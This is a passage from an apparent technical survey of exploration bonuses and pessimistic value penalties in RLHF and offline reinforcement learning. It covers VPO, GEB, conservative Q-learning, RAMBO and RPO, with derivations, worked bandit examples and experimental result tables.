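Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the value bonus, as theory defines it, doesn't lead to exploration at all. They call a bonus optimistic if it gives less encouragement to responses that the learner has already sampled often. The mixture of all past policies would measure how often, but it is hard to compute, so they use the reference policy instead. A bonus is then optimistic if its derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ falls as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ rises.

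Their central lemma concerns the KL penalty used in RLHF. Fit one reward by maximum likelihood and another with the bonus $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ added, and optimize a policy for each. According to the lemma, both lead to the same policies. The proof begins with $J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ and replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which represents the same preferences. The bonus becomes

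$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log1=0.$$

The algebra is correct, but the replacement changes the reward by $\beta\log Z(r,x)$, and $J^\star$ is the average of this term. Rafailov and colleagues chose the same zero for the reward in their proof, and with that zero no bonus can have any effect. The lemma thus shows that the choice of zero matters. It doesn't apply to VPO, where the calibration policy sets a different zero. The example with four comparisons is a counterexample, since the bonus moved the fitted preference from 0.75 to 0.83. Li and colleagues cite none of the reward-biased papers on control or bandits, and they discuss calibration only in an appendix. They object there that the derivation requires rejected responses to have an average reward of zero, which they don't have. But shifting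 the reward can always make that average zero. The better objection is that the rejected responses depend on the policy.

Li and colleagues also consider other penalties for deviating from the reference policy. With a forward KL penalty, for example, the bonus becomes $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ up to constants. This is largest when $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the bonus would pull the policy back toward responses that are already likely under the reference policy. They prove the same for a wide family of divergences, and add that the adjustments in VPO, SELM and XPO work only for the usual KL penalty.

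Calibration, however, solves the problem for every such penalty, by an argument of our own. If we set the average reward under the reference policy to zero, that policy has value zero, because it incurs no penalty. The optimal value is then at least zero, and it equals zero only if the reference policy is already optimal. A positive bonus on this value can therefore never pull the policy back to the reference.

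VPO's bonus with $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ even satisfies the condition that Li and colleagues propose, because the derivative of $-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is $-\alpha\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which falls as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rises. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the practical losses of all three methods work, and include those losses as special cases of their own framework.

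Part of the worry remains, because the condition depends on the reference policy and not on the data. It treats two responses alike if the reference policy assigns them equal probability, even when annotators have compared one many times and the other never. The three-response example satisfies the condition, yet gradient training still eliminated the untested response.

### A broader family of bonuses

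The replacement that Li and colleagues propose, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), makes the reward inside the optimal value depend on the reference policy as well. For a penalty defined by a function $f$, the bonus is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,f'(u)-f(u)\big],$$

where $u$ can be any function that falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises and stays above a certain bound. With the usual KL penalty, their three choices of $u$ give bonuses of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, averaged over reference responses. VPO has $-\log\pi$ in the same place. All of these push down the probability of the sampled responses and differ only in how hard they push at each level. Like Mei and colleagues, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses in practice.

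The formulas can't apply directly to the probabilities of whole responses. A 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has $\pi\approx10^{-60}$, so $-\pi$ would be practically zero and $1/\pi$ about $10^{60}$. Li and colleagues report stable results when the bonus is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ of the main loss, so their implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

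The comparison includes reruns of VPO, SELM and XPO, and the VPO rerun is the closest thing to an independent replication of that method. Each method was trained for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows win rates against the base model on held-out prompts, with the usual KL penalty.

| | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
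| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The three older bonuses beat DPO in three of six cases and lose in the other three, never by more than 1.5 points. Li and colleagues repeated only the DPO and GEB runs, five times each, and found standard deviations of about 1 point, so these results are no evidence that VPO, SELM or XPO improves on DPO. In the repeated runs, the GEB variants beat DPO by an average of 2.1 to 3.1 points with Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 with Llama, and five of the six differences had $p$-values below 0.05. The comparison favours GEB somewhat, because Li and colleagues chose the best of several bonus weights and DPO has no bonus weight.

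The direct evidence of exploration is mixed. Policies trained with GEB produced more responses with low probability under the reference policy, as intended. But the variety of the text, measured by the share of distinct four-word sequences, hardly changed. It was 0.842 with DPO and between 0.842 and 0.845 with GEB.

Gains were larger where good answers were initially rare. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program instead of an annotator to check the answers, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

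| | DPO | GEB, range of three variants |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

The result was the same in a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms. The best arm had a very low initial probability, and DPO settled on another arm without finding it, while all three GEB variants found it. Exploration should help most in problems like these, but Li and colleagues report no results for VPO, SELM or XPO on either, so it is unclear whether the new bonus is necessary for the gains or VPO's $-\log\pi$ would have achieved them too.

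## Value penalties for fixed data before RLHF

The preference methods of the last section add a bonus for value because the learner will soon test whatever it overrates. In this closed loop, an option that the learner wrongly judges poor never gets another try, so the lasting errors are underestimates and the bias has to push upwards. A positive bias doesn't help when the data set is fixed, as with old medical records or comparisons that a company bought once. The learner then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is often high by chance, and no later data correct the mistake.

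### The luckiest estimate

Suppose that $\bar r_a$ is an unbiased estimate of each arm's mean $\theta_a$ and that $\hat a$ is the arm with the highest estimate. For any single arm $b$, the highest estimate is at least $\bar r_b$, so its expected value is at least $\theta_b$. This is true of every arm, including the best one, and therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_a\bar r_a\big]\ \ge\ \max_a\theta_a\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\theta_{\hat a}].$$

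The second inequality holds because no choice can beat the best arm. On average, then, the winning estimate exceeds the true mean of its arm by at least the regret of the choice. The same proof works for policies if the estimated value of each policy is unbiased. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse. It runs in the opposite direction to the closed-loop inequality behind Kumar and Becker's bias.

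In our own numerical example, suppose rewards are Gaussian with unit variance. Arm A has a mean of 0.5 and 100 recorded plays, and arm B has a mean of 0.3 and only four. A learner chooses the arm with the higher sample average. This is B in 35% of data sets, and in those B's sample average is 0.82 on average, compared with its true mean of 0.3. When the learner chooses A, its sample average is about 0.51 on average. Over all data sets, the chosen arm's sample average is 0.62 on average, but its true mean is only 0.43 on average. If a learner who chose B could keep collecting data, she would need about seven more plays of B to bring an average of 0.82 below 0.5, losing 1.4 in total reward compared with playing A. If the data are fixed, she keeps choosing B and loses an average of 0.2 on every future play.

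*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for preference data. DPO favours a response whose fitted reward is slightly higher than another's, even when that reward is much more uncertain.

### Three rules with the same worst case

The curse doesn't by itself determine which arm the learner should choose. Subtracting 0.2 from both averages would remove the average disappointment in the example without changing any choice. To change the choice, the learner has to subtract more from the average of the arm with less data.

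Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that pick the arm with the highest

$$\bar r_a+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_a}}.$$

A positive $c$ gives an optimistic rule, $c=0$ a neutral one, and a negative $c$ a pessimistic one. The table shows the expected regret of a single choice between our two arms, first with the means above and then with the means swapped.

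| | A (100 plays) better by 0.2 | B (4 plays) better by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, $c=1$ | 0.131 | 0.024 |
| Neutral, $c=0$ | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Pessimistic, $c=-1$ | 0.024 | 0.131 |

Of the three rules, pessimism does best when the familiar arm is better and worst when the other arm is better. The neutral rule has the smallest worst case on these two instances.

Xiao and colleagues show that this lack of a winner is general. Let $N_{\min}$ be the number of plays of the least-played arm. Every rule has a worst-case regret of at least order $1/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$. For a suitable small $\delta$ and $K$ arms, every $c$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, with $\beta=\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}$, keeps the regret below

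$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{N_{\min}}}.$$

With high probability, every arm's average reward is within $\beta/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$ of its mean, and the adjustment moves it by at most the same amount, so the chosen arm is at most $4\beta/\sqrt{N_{\min}}$ worse than the best. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor. The result also allows a different $c$ for each arm, so it covers the reward-biased index with the sign of its bias term reversed, $\bar r_a-\alpha/2N_a$, as long as $\alpha\le2\beta\sqrt{N_{\min}}$.

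Rules could be compared more finely by how close each comes, on every instance, to the best minimax-optimal rule for that instance. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close on every instance. A rule that favours one arm does very well whenever that arm is better. No single rule can match both the rule that favours arm 1 and the rule that favours arm 2, and the factor by which it falls short grows without limit as data accumulate. In online bandits, by contrast, the Lai-Robbins bound provides a benchmark for each instance.

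The rules still differ in what they need from the data. Pessimism does well if at least one good arm has many plays. Optimism does well if there is a good arm and all the arms worse than it have many plays, which is a much stronger requirement when there are many arms. Xiao and colleagues imagine that a random set of $m$ out of $K$ arms has unlimited data and that each of the others has a single play. Their regret bound is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with probability at least

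$$1-\binom{K}{m}^{-1}.$$

This is one half for two arms but 99.6% for $K=10$ and $m=5$. The calculation compares upper bounds rather than the regrets themselves, but the simulations show the same trend. With two arms, each rule won on half of the instances, and pessimism's share of wins approached 1 as the number of arms grew. Optimism still won with 100 arms when the recorded policy had rarely played the best arms.

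### The criterion that favours pessimism

The criterion under which pessimism does stand out divides the regret on each instance by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value. The idea comes from an inequality for the pessimistic choice $\hat a$. If every mean lies within $b_a$ of its average, then

$$\theta_{a^\star}-\theta_{\hat a}\ \le\ \theta_{a^\star}-(\bar r_{\hat a}-b_{\hat a})\ \le\ \theta_{a^\star}-(\bar r_{a^\star}-b_{a^\star})\ \le\ 2b_{a^\star},$$

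where $a^\star$ is the best arm. The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The regret thus depends only on the uncertainty about the best arm, however little the learner knows about the others.

Xiao and colleagues measure an instance's difficulty by how well a statistician who knows which arm is best can estimate that arm's mean. The difficulty is the smallest expected error on that instance among estimators whose worst-case error is within a constant factor of the minimum. Read literally, this definition makes some instances too easy. The worst case is over all instances, including those where the best arm has little data, so the definition allows an estimator that guesses the mean of a well-sampled arm and happens to be right. Taking the worst case only over instances with the same best arm avoids this, and the difficulty is then of order $1/\sqrt{N_{a^\star}}$.

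In the two-arm example, the average has an expected error of 0.08 for A and 0.40 for B. Dividing the regrets in the table by these errors gives a largest ratio of 1.64 for the optimistic rule, 0.87 for the neutral rule and 0.33 for the pessimistic rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule's ratio never exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the total number of plays. No such bound exists for the other two rules.

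This justifies pessimism only for someone who accepts the weighting. Under that weighting, missing a good arm is excusable if the data hardly covered it and a serious error if they covered it well. That standard is reasonable for a hospital that wants to do at least as well as its best-documented treatment, but less suitable for someone looking for a neglected treatment.

### Conservative Q-learning

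By then, reinforcement learning researchers were already using a value penalty in practice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem of overestimated actions, which an online learner would correct by trying them. (The first author is Aviral Kumar, not the P. R. Kumar of the 1982 paper.) Their method, CQL, fits a function $Q(x,u)$ as model-free MEX does, but with discounted rewards. One version minimizes

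$$\alpha_0\,\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\log\sum_u e^{Q(x,u)}-\mathbb E_{u\sim\pi_D}Q(x,u)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{x,u}\big[(Q(x,u)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

The averages are over the data, and $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the data. The target is the observed reward plus the discounted value that the previous fit assigns to the next state. The sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum over actions, so the first term lowers $Q$ mainly for the actions where it is highest.

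Up to a constant, the first term in the bracket, $\log\sum_u e^{Q(x,u)}$, is the optimal value in RLHF, $\beta\log Z$, with $\beta=1$, a uniform reference policy and $Q$ as the reward. Subtracting the average of $Q$ under $\pi_D$ has the same effect as making $\pi_D$ the calibration policy. CQL therefore penalizes a calibrated optimal value, but it does so at every recorded state and measures fit by squared error.

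In a bandit, the connection to the reward-biased estimate is exact. Suppose the penalty falls on a single arm $a$, and let $\alpha=n\alpha_0$ for $n$ recorded plays. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_a=\bar r_a-\frac{\alpha}{N_a}+\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

The last term raises every arm's estimate by the same amount. The rest is the biased estimate for Gaussian arms, $\bar r_a+\alpha/N_a$, with the sign of $\alpha/N_a$ reversed. With $\alpha=2$, this penalty lowers arm B's average by 0.5, from 0.82 to 0.32, and arm A's by 0.02.

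The main theorem is that, for a large enough $\alpha_0$, the expected value of a policy under the fitted $Q$ is at most its true value at every recorded state, with high probability. It applies when the first term averages $Q$ over that policy's own actions instead of taking the soft maximum. Without the subtraction, the bound would hold for each action separately but would be looser. The required $\alpha_0$ falls like one over the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the weight on the summed errors, $n\alpha_0$, grows like $\sqrt n$, as in the linear bandit. But if the policy coincides with $\pi_D$, the penalty vanishes and no weight guarantees a lower bound.

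In experiments on control tasks and video games, CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, but excessive pessimism remained a concern. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with targets that span several steps of a recorded trajectory. It reports less over-pessimism and better results than single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of fixed data sets.

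### Pessimism about the starting state

A penalty at every state can exaggerate the danger, because a policy's total reward seldom depends on all the worst cases at once. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are therefore pessimistic only about the value at the starting state $x_0$. (Tengyang Xie later led the work on XPO.) For the current policy $\pi$, they choose the function $f$ that minimizes

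$$f(x_0,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(f,\pi).$$

Here $f(x_0,\pi)$ is the value that $f$ assigns to the policy at the start, and the error $\mathcal E$ measures how far $f$ violates the policy's Bellman equation in the data. After each fit, the learner shifts the policy towards actions with a high $f$ and repeats. Model-free MEX used the same subtraction in its error two years later, but its value term has the opposite sign.

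For a bandit and a policy that always plays arm $a$, the minimum is

$$\bar r_a-\frac{n}{4\lambda N_a}.$$

This is the reward-biased index with a minus sign and $\alpha=n/2\lambda$. The match is less close once the policy changes, because $f(x_0,\pi)$ is the value of the policy being evaluated rather than the optimal value.

The strongest guarantee belongs to a version with a constraint in place of the penalty. It considers every $f$ with a small enough $\mathcal E$ and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ whose lowest value over this set is highest. If the set contains the true value function, then for any other policy $\pi$,

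$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ f^{\max}_\pi-f^{\min}_{\hat\pi}\ \le\ f^{\max}_\pi-f^{\min}_\pi,$$

where the superscripts mark the highest and lowest values in the set for each policy. The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most the uncertainty about $\pi$ itself, as in the bandit inequality. For a good policy that the data cover, this uncertainty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The policy that collected the data is always covered, so the method can't do much worse than that policy.

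Like Zhan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues use a penalty because this search is intractable. Their error bound for the penalty is weaker, of order $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the constrained version. They report no experiments. *OPRIDE* later used the constrained version as the basis for learning from preferences.

### A transition model that expects the worst

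The closest relative of RBMLE fits transition probabilities. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, consider the problem

$$\max_\pi\min_\theta J(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x,u}\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_{\hat\theta},p_\theta)^2\big]\le\xi.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood model, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The average is over recorded states and actions, so the constraint doesn't restrict the model's predictions for actions missing from the data, and the model may predict the worst possible outcomes for them.

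Their algorithm, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy and changing the model so that the policy's value falls while the model still predicts the recorded transitions. With fit measured by likelihood, the model step aims to raise $\ell(\theta)-\alpha J(\pi,\theta)$. To lower the value, it follows the negative of

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(y)-Q(x,u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y,r\mid x,u)\Big],$$

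where $V(y)$ is the policy's value from the next state $y$, and the model predicts the reward as well. A transition that turns out better than expected becomes less probable, the reverse of what happens in model-based MEX.

Uehara and Sun show that, with high probability, the exact solution to the constrained problem is competitive with any policy that the data cover, and its worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value. The bound on the gap in value between the two policies contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. This bound doesn't cover the alternating updates, for which the support is experimental. Rigter and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on D4RL and find that adversarial training of the model is crucial to these results.

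### Was VPO the first?

The VPO paper claims to broaden reward-biased exploration "to the offline setting and RLHF for the first time". If this refers to the form of the objective, the claim is too strong for offline learning in general. CQL, Bellman-consistent pessimism and RAMBO appeared two to four years earlier, and all fit a model or value function to fixed data while lowering the value it implies. CQL penalizes a soft optimal value, as the offline version of VPO does. Xiao and colleagues had also used a single formula to cover both signs in their index rules. Jincheng Mei, Bo Dai and Dale Schuurmans co-wrote both that paper and the later VPO paper.

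The claim is more accurate if it is about which work influenced which. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues cite any of the reward-biased papers. Rigter and colleagues trace their approach to robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which an opponent disturbs the system during training, and their review of related work doesn't mention reward-biased estimation. The negative sign thus seems to have arisen separately, from the problem of overestimation. Liu and colleagues had already connected the two lines of work once before VPO, when they borrowed a device from CQL to stabilize the optimistic bias in MEX.

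Mei and colleagues cite both CQL and Bellman-consistent pessimism, and they present VPO as a theoretical foundation for methods like CQL. Their contribution beyond the methods above is to apply the penalty to a reward fitted by preference likelihood, in a form that is computationally practical for language models.

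## Pessimistic reward fitting from fixed preferences

In offline VPO, the developer has $N$ comparisons and can't collect more. Mei and colleagues fit a reward to them with a penalty on its optimal value, then optimize the policy for that reward:

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\big\{\ell(r)-\alpha J^\star(r)\big\},\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi J(\hat r,\pi).$$

As in the online version, the average reward under the calibration policy is zero, so $J^\star$ depends only on the log-probabilities of calibration responses. With the sign reversed, the training objective becomes

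$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_+\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_+\mid x^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_-\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_-\mid x^i)}\right)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last term has the same form as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of example responses. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the term equals $-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)]$ up to a constant and pulls the trained policy towards the reference. If the calibration responses are those that annotators preferred, the policy learns to imitate them.

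### Four comparisons with the sign reversed

The example from the online section shows what the penalty does. (The arithmetic in this part is our own.) A has won three of four comparisons with B, the reference and calibration policies are uniform, $\beta=1$, and $p$ is the policy's probability of giving A. The objective is now

$$\Big(3+\frac\alpha2\Big)\log p+\Big(1+\frac\alpha2\Big)\log(1-p),\qquad\text{with its peak at}\quad p=\frac{3+\alpha/2}{4+\alpha}.$$

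This is 0.75 with no penalty, 0.70 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.67 at $\alpha=2$, and it approaches 0.5 as $\alpha$ grows. The penalty has the same effect as adding $\alpha/2$ wins, called pseudo-counts, to each response. A maximum therefore exists for every positive $\alpha$, whereas the bonus subtracted wins and left no maximum for large $\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$ the result is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. If A had won 300 of 400 comparisons, the penalty at $\alpha=2$ would lower $p$ only to 0.749.

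Developers usually choose a smaller $\beta$, which makes the policy much more sensitive to small differences in reward. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO turns the record of three wins to one into odds of $3^{10}$ to 1 for A, so the policy gives A 99.998% of the time. A penalty with $\alpha=2$ lowers this to 89%.

We now add a third response, C, which no annotator has compared with anything, and return to $\beta=1$. The likelihood doesn't depend on C's reward, so C can have any probability between 0 and 1 under DPO's objective. With the penalty, the slope of $J^\star$ with respect to C's reward, $\pi_r(C)-\tfrac13$, must be zero at the fit. C therefore has its reference probability of 1/3, however small $\alpha$ is. At $\alpha=2$, A has a probability of 46% and B has 21%.

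So with uniform calibration the penalty neither promotes an untested response nor eliminates it. Calibrating on the preferred responses does eliminate it in this example. The preferred response is A three times out of four, B once and C never, so the slope for C is $\pi_r(C)$, which is always positive, and the penalty lowers C's reward without limit. Between A and B, $p$ stays at 0.75 whatever the weight, because the extra wins come in the same ratio as the real ones, so this calibration adds no doubt about the tested responses.

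Barla and colleagues object that DPO ignores uncertainty. The value penalty contains no measure of uncertainty either, but it partly addresses their objection because its pseudo-counts matter most where real counts are low. Suppose A has beaten B in 60 of 100 comparisons and C has beaten B in three of four. The table gives the fitted leads of A and C over B, with uniform calibration and $\beta=1$.

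| | A's lead over B (100 comparisons) | C's lead over B (4 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| $\alpha=10$ | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| $\alpha=20$ | 0.37 | 0.35 |

DPO strongly favours C based on four comparisons. The penalty hardly changes the well-tested lead but cuts C's lead by more than half. At $\alpha=10$, about the square root of the number of comparisons, C is still slightly ahead, but at $\alpha=20$ the order reverses.

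### When a minimum meets a maximum

With a bonus, the learner maximizes over both the reward and the policy, so the order of the two steps doesn't matter. With a penalty, offline VPO solves

$$\min_r\max_\pi\big\{\alpha J(r,\pi)-\ell(r)\big\},$$

whereas a learner who wants the best worst case puts the maximum outside, which can lead to a different policy.

Suppose there are two arms, no KL term, and a class of only two reward functions, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, which fit the data equally well. Both have an optimal value of 0.5, so the penalty can't separate them. The learner picks one and plays the arm with the higher reward under it, which is worth $-0.5$ if the other reward function is the true one. Playing each arm half the time would guarantee a value of 0. The problem disappears if the class also contains the average of the two reward functions, $(0,0)$. Its optimal value is 0,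 and it fits at least as well because the log-likelihood is concave, so the penalty selects it.

Mei and colleagues prove that $(\hat r,\hat\pi)$ is a saddle point, meaning that no other reward lowers $\alpha J(r,\hat\pi)-\ell(r)$ and no other policy raises $J(\hat r,\pi)$. At a saddle point the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter, so $\hat\pi$ also maximizes the penalized worst case. The lemma requires the objective to be convex in the reward and strongly concave in the policy. Convexity holds if every average of two allowed rewards is also allowed, as with linear rewards. The KL term makes the objective strongly concave in the policy.

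The KL term also resolves a difficulty from the first section, where the penalty left two cafés tied. By our calculation, the saddle-point policy in that example goes to the new café with probability 0.17. We can't recover this probability from the fitted reward, because every mixture of the two cafés is optimal under it. With a KL term, each reward has only one optimal policy, so fitting the reward is enough to determine the policy.

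For a language model, the lemma describes an ideal case. The objective is convex in the rewards but not in the weights of a neural network. If the network could represent every policy, the corresponding rewards would form a convex set. Real networks only approximate this, and training may stop at a local optimum. The penalty amounts to a confidence set whose width varies by policy.

### What the penalty guarantees

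Let $\pi^\star$ be the optimal policy for the true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, the loss from using it is at most

$$\underbrace{J(r_{\text{true}},\pi^\star)-J(\hat r,\pi^\star)}_{\text{undervaluation of the best policy}}+\underbrace{J(\hat r,\hat\pi)-J(r_{\text{true}},\hat\pi)}_{\text{overvaluation of the learned policy}}.$$

The saddle point limits the overvaluation directly, because the true reward can't score better than $\hat r$ against $\hat\pi$:

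$$J(\hat r,\hat\pi)-J(r_{\text{true}},\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r_{\text{true}})}{\alpha}.$$

The proofs for the optimistic methods have the same kind of right-hand side, but there it limits how far the estimate undervalues the optimum. With a bonus, new data have to correct the overvaluation. With a penalty there are no new data, and the undervaluation stays small only if the fixed data cover the best policy. (The published proof has $\hat r$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ the wrong way round in this step, which adds terms that the bound doesn't need.)

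A larger $\alpha$ reduces the overvaluation but pulls the reward further from its maximum likelihood estimate. Mei and colleagues balance the two with $\alpha=\sqrt N$. For linear rewards with features $\phi$, they prove that with high probability the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\,\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^\star}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\Big\|_{(\Sigma+I/N)^{-1}}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N},$$

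where $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the comparisons and $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses. The norm measures coverage. If the best policy depends on a feature that differs by 1 in only 1% of the comparisons and is equal in the rest, the norm is about 10. If that feature never differs, the norm is $\sqrt N$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt N$ in front, and more data of the same kind don't help.

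The constants weaken the result in two ways. First, they grow like $e^C$ for rewards between $-C$ and $C$, but the correct rate seems to be $e^{2C}$, because two such rewards can differ by $2C$ and the paper's own online proof has $e^{2C}$ at the same point. For $C=5$, this factor is about 22,000 instead of 148. Second, the constants depend on how far the learned policy departs from the calibration policy in directions that the data cover poorly. Nobody knows this distance before training, and the general bound on it uses the worst-covered direction. Without further argument, the theorem therefore requires data that cover every direction, although pessimism is supposed to need data only about one good policy.

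### The same loss from a worst-case argument

At about the same time, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrived at the same loss from the opposite direction. Their method is regularized preference optimization (RPO). It starts from the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]-\frac{\ell(r)}{N}\Big\}.$$

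Pessimistic reward fitting chooses the reward function that minimizes the policy's expected reward plus a penalty for fitting the fixed preference data poorly. The objective subtracts the expected reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ so that adding a constant to the reward function has no effect.

This form is hard to train with, so Liu and colleagues exchange the maximum and the minimum. A classical minimax theorem permits this if the reward class is compact and satisfies a slightly weaker condition than convexity. The maximum over policies is then $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(r,x)]$, as before, and the substitution behind DPO gives

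$$\min_\pi\Big\{\text{DPO loss}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The DPO loss here is an average, so multiplying the objective by $N$ gives offline VPO with $\alpha=N\eta$ and the baseline policy as the calibration policy.

Despite this match, RPO didn't develop out of reward-biased estimation. Liu and colleagues cite none of the reward-biased papers on control or bandits. They place their work in the literature on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and discuss a similar max-min objective that Zhan and colleagues had mentioned for preference data. The one link to the reward-biased tradition is in the proof, which uses a result from *Maximize to Explore*, co-written by four of the same authors, to bound how much better a false reward can fit the data than the true one.

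The worst-case route also leads to a better coverage condition. Let $R$ be the range of the rewards and $\pi$ any policy that the learner wants to match. With $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt N$, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of $\pi$'s by at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big[\tfrac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

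Here $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class. The coefficient $C_\pi$ compares a false reward's error on responses from $\pi$ and the baseline with its typical error on the pairs in the data. The data must cover $\pi$ and the baseline, but not the learned policy. The exponential factor is again so large that, with $R=10$ and $C_\pi=\iota=1$, the first term falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only after about $3.5\times10^{15}$ comparisons.

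The KL penalty already in DPO does not prevent overoptimization, as Liu and colleagues show with a three-response example. The true rewards of responses a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a comparison in which a beat b. Any policy that never gives b minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives the worst response, c, half the time. The KL penalty applies to the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, so if the data don't determine c's reward, they don't determine its probability either. RPO with the preferred responses as baseline adds $\log\pi(a)$ to the objective, and the policy then always gives a.

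They make the same point with gradients. The gradient from each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ changes the size of that gradient but not its direction. The SFT term adds a gradient in a different direction. Practitioners found such terms useful before anyone derived them from pessimism. DPO-Positive, for example, adds a term to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers.

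### Experiments with VPO and RPO

The offline tests of VPO begin with the same two synthetic bandits as the online tests. Over 50 runs, the penalized fit consistently came closer to the optimum than plain maximum likelihood did.

For language models, Mei and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each training question with each wrong one, which gave three comparisons per question, and used the correct answers as calibration responses. They trained Flan-T5-XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models for 3,000 steps and tested them on 1,172 questions every 500 steps. The baselines were DPO and IPO, a variant that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10 and reported results for $\alpha=1$.

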